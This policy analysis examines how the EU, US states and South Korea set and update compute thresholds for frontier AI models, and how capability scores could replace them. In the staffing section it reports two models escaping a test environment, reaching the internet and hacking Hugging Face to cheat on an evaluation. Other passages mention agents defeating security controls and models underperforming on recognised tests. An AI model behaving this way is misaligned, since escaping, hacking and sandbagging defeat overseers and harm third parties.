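The Commission has spent much longer deciding whether to use the procedure than the procedure itself takes. More than 22 months passed between France's request and early December 2026, enough for three consecutive six-month procedures. At the older rates, the largest training runs would have grown 13- to 20-fold in that time, and the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen 8- to 74-fold.

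### The debate since January 2025

France made its request in a document dated 20 January 2025, which the news service MLex covered in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). It asked the Commission to update the threshold and the other criteria and indicators for systemic risk by 2 August 2025, when the duties for model providers would start to apply. To allow for an ordinary objection period, the Commission would have needed an act ready for notification by about 2 May, which was tight but possible, as it was 102 days after the date of the document.

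MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began, independent experts who had helped draft the risk chapters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also called for a higher threshold. By then, the Commission could have changed the threshold in time only if Parliament and the Council had both said almost at once that they would not object.

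At the end of that month, the Commission planned to brief governments on an update at the next meeting of the European AI Board, where member states advise on how to apply the Act. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) gave the date as 18 September. The Commission then moved the meeting to 24 October because of delays to other work on AI, according to *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back* (Bertuzzi, 2025). When the Board met, a main topic was the Commission's strategy for spreading AI through European industry, according to ERTICO's *AI strategy and implementation of the AI Act*. It is unclear whether governments also got their briefing on the threshold.

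A study by Erben and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre also appeared in October 2025. It recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which gave the Commission technical support for the change that France wanted. But Erben and colleagues had written it before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and that release weakened the case for an increase.

The update next appeared in an internal list of the Commission's priorities for 2026, which Bertuzzi (2026) revealed that February in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. According to Simmons & Simmons, the Commission had tentatively scheduled a delegated act on the compute threshold for that year and had put off further work on the qualitative criteria for systemic risk, which supplement the threshold. This order is odd because a higher threshold would leave more models for the Commission to designate individually,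 and clearer criteria would make that easier.

Even the tentative plan looked doubtful two months later, when Bertuzzi reported on 9 April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. The Commission again had to adopt an act by about 2 May for a new threshold to apply by 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers began. It did not, so the rules became enforceable with the threshold from 2023. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described the start of enforcement as making Brussels the world's top AI regulator.

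Meanwhile, the EU amended the AI Act itself through the Digital Omnibus on AI, now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, and the Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 includes its changes. The full legislative process took about eight months, whereas the delegated-act procedure, which is meant to be quicker, had produced nothing in eighteen. The omnibus left Article 51 unchanged and amended Article 97 only to add other delegated powers, so the Commission's power over the compute threshold kept its original terms.

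As of early December 2026, there seems to be no draft or adopted delegated act on the threshold. The consolidated Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission adopted an act this month, the ordinary objection period would run until March 2027.

The Commission has had plenty of opportunities to discuss the matter. It lists six AI Board meetings since the original date for the briefing. At the latest, on 18 November 2026, members discussed recent technological and policy developments, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). On 16 November, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, gave the Act's Advisory Forum a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, as Uuk reports. The Act's scientific panel met on 23 November, in person for the first time, according to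 the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission is therefore collecting the kind of information it would need for an update, whether or not it intends to make one.

### Governments, companies and experts

France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi. France's economy ministry was trying to promote start-ups such as the language model developer Mistral AI. Germany's digital ministry was also discussing with the Commission how to avoid overregulating AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84*.

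Some companies want the same change. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asks the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP quickly, ideally before 2 August 2025. It mainly argues that 10^25 is too blunt and covers less capable models than the legislators intended. This fairly describes the effect of a fixed threshold, which still covers old frontier models after more capable ones have overtaken them.

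The paper also recommends that the Commission stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, because only some of that data ends up in training and developers cannot isolate the compute used for that portion. Together, the two changes would have narrowed the law considerably. A model that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 4 × 10^25 FLOP for generating synthetic data would exceed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's current count, but not under the proposed one.

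The paper also concedes that a compute threshold can miss large performance gains from relatively little compute. This is an argument against relying on 10^26 as much as against 10^25. The paper proposes capability tests as an optional alternative, but it would keep compute for now because benchmarks soon stop distinguishing between models and nobody has standardised them.

The experts behind the code of practice had different reasons. According to MLex, they requested a higher threshold along with regular reviews of the code, a new team to anticipate technical developments and a dramatic increase in the AI Office's staff. They were proposing that a larger office examine fewer models more thoroughly. A government that takes up only the higher threshold gets lighter regulation without the closer examination meant to accompany it. Some experts, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio,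 also wanted providers to be able to rebut a model's classification, according to Bertuzzi.

The main argument for leaving the threshold alone is predictability. A company deciding how large a model to train wants to know which rules will apply when it finishes, and Bertuzzi describes the update as an early test of how well the Act can combine adaptability with legal certainty. But the Commission has left the figure unchanged without committing to keep it. A company that planned a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2026 had to prepare for the heavier duties while knowing that a delegated act might remove them within the year. The Commission could have helped that company by publishing a decision to keep 10^25 until a given date.

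Algorithmic progress is a good reason to lower the threshold, but no government seems to have asked for this. A lower threshold would also cause practical problems, because providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of their model meeting it. If the threshold fell to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, for example, notifications for hundreds of models might be due at once. The delegated act would need a transition period or a much lighter form of notification, and lighter notification would probably require new legislation.

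The Commission has preferred to keep the update apart from its wider effort to simplify digital rules, although France made its request as a contribution to that effort. One advantage is that a delegated act changes only one provision, while a bill such as the omnibus lets Parliament and the Council reopen any part of the law they can agree to change. Keeping the two apart also makes it easier to present a higher threshold as a technical correction rather than a concession to industry. The drawback is that the delegated act had no political deadline, whereas the omnibus had to postpone the high-risk rules before they took effect.

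### Staffing the enforcement unit

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, or about two per staff member. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, their forecast is 24 models, or two for every three staff members.

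These ratios overstate the case for 10^26, because much of the work concerns companies rather than individual models. A staff of 36 amounts to three people for each of the twelve developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. That is still very few for companies that release new models every few months, particularly since some staff must also handle urgent cases.

One such case came up the week before Stan's article, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, to cheat on an evaluation. Incidents at the leading companies take up staff time wherever the threshold is. A higher threshold would save the unit work on older and smaller models, but the unit is least likely to spend time on those anyway.

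The unit can also draw on outside experts, although the Commission has been slow to arrange this. Simmons & Simmons reports that the Commission put off several measures in February 2026, including rules for paying the scientific panel.

### What the delay has cost

GPT-4 and the other older models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP remain under the heavier duties. This has placed little burden on their developers so far, because the Act gives providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

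The delay has mattered more for models released since August 2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that about 15 new models will fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in 2026. The true number may be higher, because fewer models than they forecast seem to have passed 10^26. The extra cost of the heavier duties is probably small for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, because these companies run a safety programme for their largest models anyway. The cost is larger for a company with no model above 10^26. Alibaba may be such a company, since its Qwen3-Max took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but how much more is uncertain.

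However, the delay has kept some important models covered. If the Commission had met France's deadline and set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the change would have taken effect in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5. GPT-5 may well have used less compute than that, so the presumption might not have applied to OpenAI's flagship model. The Commission could still have designated it, but had no enforcement powers at the time.

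Raising the threshold would not have covered the capable models it misses. To cover both DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, the Commission would have had to cut the threshold to about a quarter of its present level, and nobody was pressing it to do that. If the Act should cover every model as capable as GPT-4 was in 2023, algorithmic progress has made the failure to lower the threshold a far more serious problem than the failure to raise it.

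So far, the delay has cost companies some money and taken up some of a small office's time, but it has probably led to better coverage of leading models than a 10^26 threshold would have. The burden will grow on 2 August 2027, when the duties start to apply to older models still on the market. To exempt those models before then, the Commission would have to adopt a delegated act by about 2 May 2027, which means finishing a draft by early February.

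## Updating thresholds in the United States and South Korea

The United States repeatedly updated an earlier computing threshold in the 1990s and 2000s. American companies needed a licence to export computers above a certain speed to countries such as Russia and China, and presidents raised the limit as ordinary computers caught up with it. Since 2023, AI thresholds in the United States and South Korea have appeared in an executive order, federal rules, three state laws and a decree, nearly always at 10^26 operations. Governments have abolished some of these thresholds, but no government seems to have changed the number in one that was in force.

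### Export limits on high-performance computers

Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which measures speed, whereas the AI thresholds count total operations. In August 2000, the President raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. IT World Canada reported that the Bush administration raised it from 85,000 to 190,000 around the start of 2002. The limit had grown nearly sevenfold in less than a year and a half, or roughly fourfold a year, close to the rate at which the largest AI training runs grew until 2025. The administration expected machines built from 32 of Intel's Itanium processors to be sold in large numbers within months, and thought other countries would sell them if American companies could not.

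Congress had tried to slow such changes. Under the defence authorisation act of November 1997, the President had to send Congress a report that justified each new level and assessed how other countries' military use of such computers would affect national security. A waiting period followed, which *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56* gives as 60 days, not counting days after Congress has adjourned for good. But the wait applied to a related rule requiring exporters to notify the government before a sale, so the President could still change the licence limit itself at once.

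The reports did little to improve the decisions. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had found that an earlier relaxation, in 1996, relied on a Stanford University study that gave too little evidence that fast computers had become impossible to control. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) concluded that the report behind the next increase did not fully address what Congress had asked for. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis after the rise to 190,000, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found gaps. The increases went ahead anyway. Requiring officials to explain a change lets outsiders check their reasoning, but it does not restrain officials if a poor explanation has no consequences.

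MTOPS itself failed because buyers could link many slower computers into a cluster as powerful as a machine above the limit. After a review in December 2000, GAO reported that clustering had made the controls ineffective and called MTOPS "outdated and invalid". The Congressional Research Service (2003) found no consensus on a replacement. Congress could keep MTOPS, choose another benchmark or drop the controls. By June 2006, the government had switched to another speed measure, weighted teraflops.

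Replacing the measure took about five years, while the government could change the threshold in months. An AI regulator who concludes that training compute no longer tracks capability should expect the same difficulty, because agreeing on a new measure is much harder than agreeing on a higher threshold.

### Federal orders and rules on AI

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report, and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary issued a definition, a threshold of 10^26 operations applied. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

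The order was revoked before its threshold could become outdated. The first models known to exceed the threshold, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, came out a month later, in February 2025. The order also covered planned training runs, so it may have applied to these models during development.

The AI Diffusion rule, an export control, was even shorter-lived. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025 and announced its withdrawal in May. Its threshold for model parameters may have moved with the best open-weight model, though this is unconfirmed. If it did, it was the only compute threshold among these American measures that adjusted itself.

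Trump signed his own order on frontier models shortly before 4 June 2026. Roll Call reported that it set up voluntary reviews by federal agencies. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the order sets no compute figure and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency. The director could revise the figure quickly, but outsiders would have little chance to examine the reasons. The figure would also matter less than a threshold that triggers legal duties, because the reviews are voluntary.

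### California's change from regulation to advice

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have let an agency change the threshold without a vote of the Legislature each time. According to LegiPlex's summary, the Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The yearly regulations would have only partly met this objection, because the bill's cost condition would still have exempted cheaper models.

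SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, fixes the figure in the statute. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, which reproduces the clause, the department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It sends these recommendations to the Legislature, which must pass a bill to change the definitions. An analysis for the California Assembly describes the department's role as offering guidance.

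Orrick presents the yearly review as a response to scope creep as more models cross the threshold. The statute supports this narrow reading because it calls for a definition that applies to models "at the frontier". The department could recommend a lower threshold if frontier models started to need less compute, but it would have more trouble justifying one on the grounds that small models had acquired a dangerous ability that frontier models already had. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 therefore also applies to SB 53, and the review offers no clear way to address it.

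Under the clause, the department must also consider whether developers can tell as early as possible, ideally before training, that the law will cover them, whether coverage is simple to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour a plain compute figure. Developers would find it harder to predict whether they will cross a relative threshold, which depends on what rivals do, or a threshold based on test scores, which nobody knows before the model exists. The department must also consult companies, academics, open-source developers and public bodies, and align its advice with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes.

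The department has started this work by collecting comments through an online form, but it reviews only those it received before 1 June 2026. It told contributors to leave out confidential information, since it may publish their responses under their names. Publishing responses makes the process more open, but developers could not use the form to provide unpublished compute figures, which the department most needs. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, showed that a report was due every January until 2039 and that none had been filed. The department does not appear to have published its first recommendations by early December.

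Any change that follows will be slow, because most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass. A change recommended in January 2027 would normally become law in January 2028, 19 months after the department's deadline for comments. In that time, the largest training runs would grow 9- to 13-fold at the rates seen before mid-2025, or 3.5-fold at the slower average pace of the largest known runs since December 2023. The compute needed for a given ability would fall 6- to 38-fold if algorithmic efficiency grows 3- to 10-fold a year. The Legislature could act sooner with an urgency bill, but that requires a two-thirds majority.

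For now, the slow process probably does little harm to a law meant to follow the frontier. Crowell & Moring, writing after Illinois passed its law in 2026, counted only a handful of models above 10^26. The department could reasonably recommend no change in its first report, but later reports will matter more. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on the state continuing to update its definition of "frontier". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led by Scott Singer, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

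Since September 2026, California has focused much more on what developers must do than on which developers the law covers. After a series of incidents in which AI agents defeated security controls and hacked other companies, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked for advice on amending the state's AI safety laws. It listed on-site auditors, independent checks of companies' safety documents, a "kill switch" and broader incident reporting, but not the compute threshold. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

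The resulting proposals, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include baseline standards for all AI companies, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. The announcement gives no new compute figure. If the state sets standards for every AI company, the compute threshold will matter less. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the Legislature on the proposals starting in January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

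Another California bill would return to letting an agency change a numerical limit. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker want to limit the share of computing power that the largest AI laboratories can spend on recursive self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. These limits concern how a company divides its computing power, so changing them would not update the 10^26 threshold. The quarterly schedule does suggest that some California politicians now consider a yearly recommendation too slow for this kind of number.

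### New York and Illinois

New York rewrote its definitions in less than three months. Under the New York State Senate's text of the original RAISE Act, only another law could change the thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and that she had agreed on changes with the legislature. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, dates the amending bill to 6 January 2026 and Hochul's signature to 27 March. The bill kept the compute figure but replaced the conditions around it. Its speed shows that a legislature can act faster than the EU's delegated-act procedure normally allows if politicians have already reached a deal.

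The amended act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can adopt regulations to implement the act. The office probably cannot change the 10^26 figure this way, because the figure is part of the statute's definition of a frontier model and an agency cannot normally rewrite a statute by regulation. From January 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with "recommended updates to this article, if any". This duty is weaker than California's, because New York's office does not have to review each definition.

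New York's office, however, may be better equipped to give advice. Under the New York State Senate's amended text, large frontier developers must normally send the office a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also file disclosure statements and pay the office's running costs. A regulator with its own funding and regular contact with developers is better placed than a department that relies on public comments to judge whether a threshold still works.

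Illinois, whose law uses the same compute and revenue figures, put its emergency management agency in charge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The three states' laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, according to Crowell & Moring. One state can therefore make the rules stricter nationwide but can't relax them on its own. If California raised its threshold to 5 × 10^26 operations, a developer with a model trained on 2 × 10^26 would still have similar duties in New York and Illinois. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, developers across the country would have to comply with the stricter figure.

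### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress could replace all three state thresholds with a federal one. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 could override the three states' frontier laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's definitions largely match those of the states, so developers would still face a threshold.

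In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill they had developed as part of the same framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could adopt rules after public notice and comment. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a power to raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but mentions no power to lower them.

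Letting the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it suits a law meant to follow the frontier, and it prevents an official from extending the law to ever smaller companies. But if small models became dangerous, or if the Under Secretary raised the threshold too far, Congress would have to lower it. The power might also influence California's threshold, because SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with federal definitions.

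The bill went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan outlined a revised version in November with a federal floor on AI legislation. A floor would normally let states keep stricter thresholds, but the June draft would have overridden them. Congress does not appear to have passed either bill by early December.

### South Korea's decree

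South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, sets out safety duties in Article 32 but leaves the threshold to the government. The government then defined "high-performance" AI by decree, which did not require another vote in the Assembly.

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT released a version of the AI Basic Act's enforcement decree in September 2025. It took public comments until 22 December, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The President signed the decree on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). This was about four months after the September version and one day before the Act took effect.

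The ministry's criterion is cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakenly gives the threshold in operations per second.

South Korea's law apparently sets other conditions besides compute. The US International Trade Administration also lists the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The law firm Baker Botts describes a draft ministry notice that combined the 10^26 figure with other risk-based criteria. If a model has to meet all the conditions, officials could narrow the law's scope without changing the compute threshold by interpreting the other criteria strictly, but those criteria would not let them cover a dangerous model trained with less compute.

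Asia Business Daily reported that in September 2025 the ministry believed no model in the world met the 10^26 standard, although it expected some to soon. Epoch AI's table for the same month lists three models above that figure. The ministry may have counted only models whose developers had confirmed their compute, or it may also have been applying its other conditions. If officials don't know which models exceed the threshold, they will have trouble judging when to change it.

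The government has since shown that it can amend the decree quickly, approving a revised version on 14 July 2026, less than six months after the President signed the original. According to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026), the revision followed an amendment to the Act and dealt with matters such as public procurement and support for start-ups. MLex does not mention a change to the compute threshold.

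### Speed, durability and accountability

The table compares the four ways of setting or changing a threshold. The times are estimates based on the cases above and on normal legislative practice.

| Route | Speed | Durability | Accountability | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, such as Order 14110 | Potentially immediate | Low, because any later president can revoke it | No vote or public comment required | Abolished after less than 15 months |
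| Agency rule, as in SB 1047 or the FRONTIER Act | Several months to more than a year | Depends on the law or order behind it | Public comment and usually court review | Order 14110's rule never completed, SB 1047 vetoed, FRONTIER Act pending |
| Yearly recommendation to a legislature, as in SB 53 | About a year after the report | High | Public advice followed by a vote | First report due by 1 January 2027 |
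| Decree, as in South Korea | About four months | High for the duties, lower for the number | Public comment but no parliamentary vote | In force, with no known change to the number |

How durable the rules are depends mostly on where a government puts the duties. Executive Order 14110 contained both the duties and the threshold, so Trump removed both when he revoked it. In South Korea, the government can change the threshold while the duties remain in the Act. California's arrangement protects both, but lawmakers must pass a bill to make even a minor correction.

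South Korea's approach looks best for keeping a threshold current, but it gives the executive considerable freedom. A ministry that wanted to promote Korean developers could propose a threshold high enough to exempt them, and the National Assembly would not have to approve it. The American export limits suggest that requiring the executive to publish its reasons would not be enough to prevent this. A legislature could instead let the executive move the threshold within a fixed range, such as 10^25 to 10^27, and require a legislative vote to move it outside that range.

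Both changes reduced the burden on companies, but they also differ in whether anyone still had duties afterwards. The Bush administration updated the export limit by raising it to 190,000 MTOPS, and companies still needed a licence to sell faster computers to the countries concerned. When Trump revoked Order 14110, he abolished its reporting threshold. Developers no longer had to report under the order, and no other mandatory federal threshold took its place.

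Raising a threshold far enough can have nearly the same effect as abolishing the duties it triggers. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 today, the law would exempt every model on Epoch AI's list of known training runs. Its duties would remain in the statute but might apply to only one or two models, or to none.

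## Catching capable models that fall below the threshold

Any compute threshold misclassifies some models, even if legislators keep it current. DeepSeek's R1 was among the leading reasoning models in early 2025, but its training took less than half of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 is still above that threshold, although newer models far outperform it. A law can correct such errors one model at a time by letting the regulator add capable models below the threshold and letting providers contest the classification of weak models above it. The EU AI Act allows both, while California's law on frontier models allows neither.

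### Designation and rebuttal in the EU

Under Article 51(1), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a general-purpose model enters the systemic-risk category if an evaluation with suitable tools, such as benchmarks, shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can therefore still qualify on its test results.

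Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. According to *Recital 113*, this power is meant for models not previously known to meet the requirements, or whose providers failed to notify the Commission.

The criteria are in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*, which begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. These would have helped the European Commission make a case for designating R1, which has 671 billion parameters, but weakened the case for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, which has only 32 billion. For a small model, the Commission would have to rely on other criteria, and it notes in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The Commission can also amend the criteria by delegated act.

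Designation works best for models that reach the frontier with little compute. Because the Act's standard for capability is the most advanced models, a model that only matches the leaders of two years ago doesn't qualify on capability, even if those leaders could already help someone build a weapon. The Commission could try to argue that such a model has an equivalent impact, but it would have to show this for each small model, and there may be hundreds.

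Providers of models above the threshold can submit arguments against the classification, and under Article 52(3) of the EU AI Act the Commission assesses whether those arguments are sufficiently substantiated. GPT-4's provider could compare its test scores with those of current models. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can later ask for a reassessment, but Article 52(5) requires objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision.

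It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model or accepted any rebuttal. Both procedures require evidence of how a model compares with the most advanced ones, but the Act does not specify which tests to use or what score is high enough.

### One capability score from many tests

To fill that gap, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose combining the results of several benchmarks into one score using principal component analysis (PCA). Their study, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

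Suppose a regulator gives two tests to 30 models and plots each model as a point, with one test on each axis. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so the points form a long, narrow cloud. PCA finds the line that runs along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on that line is its capability score. The calculation works in the same way with more tests:

score = Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

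Here xᵢ is the model's result on test i, mᵢ is the average result of all the models, sᵢ measures how widely their results vary, and wᵢ is the weight that PCA gives the test.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models and four tests: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark called MATH, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. A single line accounted for 69% of the variation in the results. With each result written as a fraction of 1, the formula became

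score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

For DeepSeek-V3, this gives

2.60 × 0.763 + 3.27 × 0.551 + 2.30 × 0.662 + 1.98 × 0.884 − 5.25 ≈ 1.81,

or 1.83 with unrounded weights. The regulator then picks a reference model and uses its score as the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration.

| Model | Training compute | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | MATH | HumanEval | Score |
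|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 76% | 55% | 66% | 88% | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o (cut-off) | Undisclosed | 74% | 44% | 48% | 90% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 73% | 36% | 45% | 83% | 0.52 |

The score gives the opposite result from the compute threshold for the other two models. DeepSeek-V3 is below the EU's compute threshold but scores well above the cut-off, while Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold but scores below the cut-off.

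How many models qualify depends on the reference model. Nine of the 33 models scored at least as high as GPT-4o. If the regulator had chosen OpenAI's o1-preview instead, only o1-preview and o3-mini would have qualified, not DeepSeek-V3. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the regulator, though they say o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025.

Models near the cut-off are hard to classify reliably. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and about four more correct answers to GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions would have put it above GPT-4o. The ranking as a whole is steadier. Only about 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order when Hobbhahn and colleagues left out MMLU-Pro. The four tests have nearly equal weights, so a plain average would work almost as well and be easier to explain in court.

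### Weaknesses of a capability score

Hobbhahn and colleagues would treat a test as saturated and replace it when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its maximum. They thought HumanEval might have stopped separating frontier models by May 2025. Under their formula, a perfect model would score 4.90, so scores would bunch together just below that figure as models improved. They therefore recommend updating the tests, cut-off and instructions every six months.

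Replacing tests makes it harder to compare scores over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the work in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduces this problem. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the index estimates each benchmark's difficulty along with each model's ability, so a model's score can come from any subset of the tests. A regulator using the index could retire an old test without starting a new scale.

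Developers can also distort the results. The greater danger for a regulator is a company that lowers its score to escape the law. A company that inflates its score by training on published test questions misleads buyers, but only brings its model under closer supervision. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower a score, rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect it, and let the regulator's own result prevail if it is substantially higher. They also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would think less of the model. This incentive works for a chatbot sold to the public but gives little protection when a developer keeps its model for internal use.

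Public tests let providers check their own models, but the questions can more easily end up in training data. The regulator could keep a second set of questions private and compare models' scores on the two sets.

A model may also recognise a test and perform worse on it than in ordinary use. Well-known multiple-choice questions are probably easy to recognise. The safeguards above address developers' tactics, so they might not reveal a model that underperforms without its developer's knowledge. The regulator would need to compare test scores with performance on real work, especially for a model just below the cut-off.

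Testing mistakes can matter as much as deception. In the study's trial, DeepSeek-R1 came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. A regulator who trusted that score would have missed a model that designation should catch. The results also give Meta's small Llama 2 7B 73% on MATH, the same as o1-preview, which is almost certainly an error. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that their data have faults and that real use would require far more rigour, including standard instructions for each test. For capable models, those instructions would also have to specify a large enough inference budget.

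Even an accurate score measures general ability rather than danger. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the AI Act, and noted that these benchmarks were not designed to measure systemic risks. A specialised biology model could have a poor general score and still help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

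Finally, nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer can forecast its score from planned training compute, but Hobbhahn and colleagues caution that such predictions are still unreliable. A law that relied only on test scores could not require a company to secure its systems before a large training run.

### Counting users

Another study for the Joint Research Centre, led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, proposes measuring a model's reach, the number of people who interact with it directly. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, providers would report user numbers to the AI Office every month unless they have only a few thousand users. Models with millions of users could face more oversight. The measure addresses harms such as bias and misinformation, which a mediocre but popular model can spread widely, but it would not catch a dangerous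 model with a few dozen users. It would also bring more providers under the rules and require expertise in social effects.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that needs no test questions. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at each of n positions, then

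log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ.

Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the loss in scaling laws, and lower is better. For example, if a model gives the correct token a probability of 50% at one position and 20% at the next, its log-perplexity over the two positions is about 1.15.

OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

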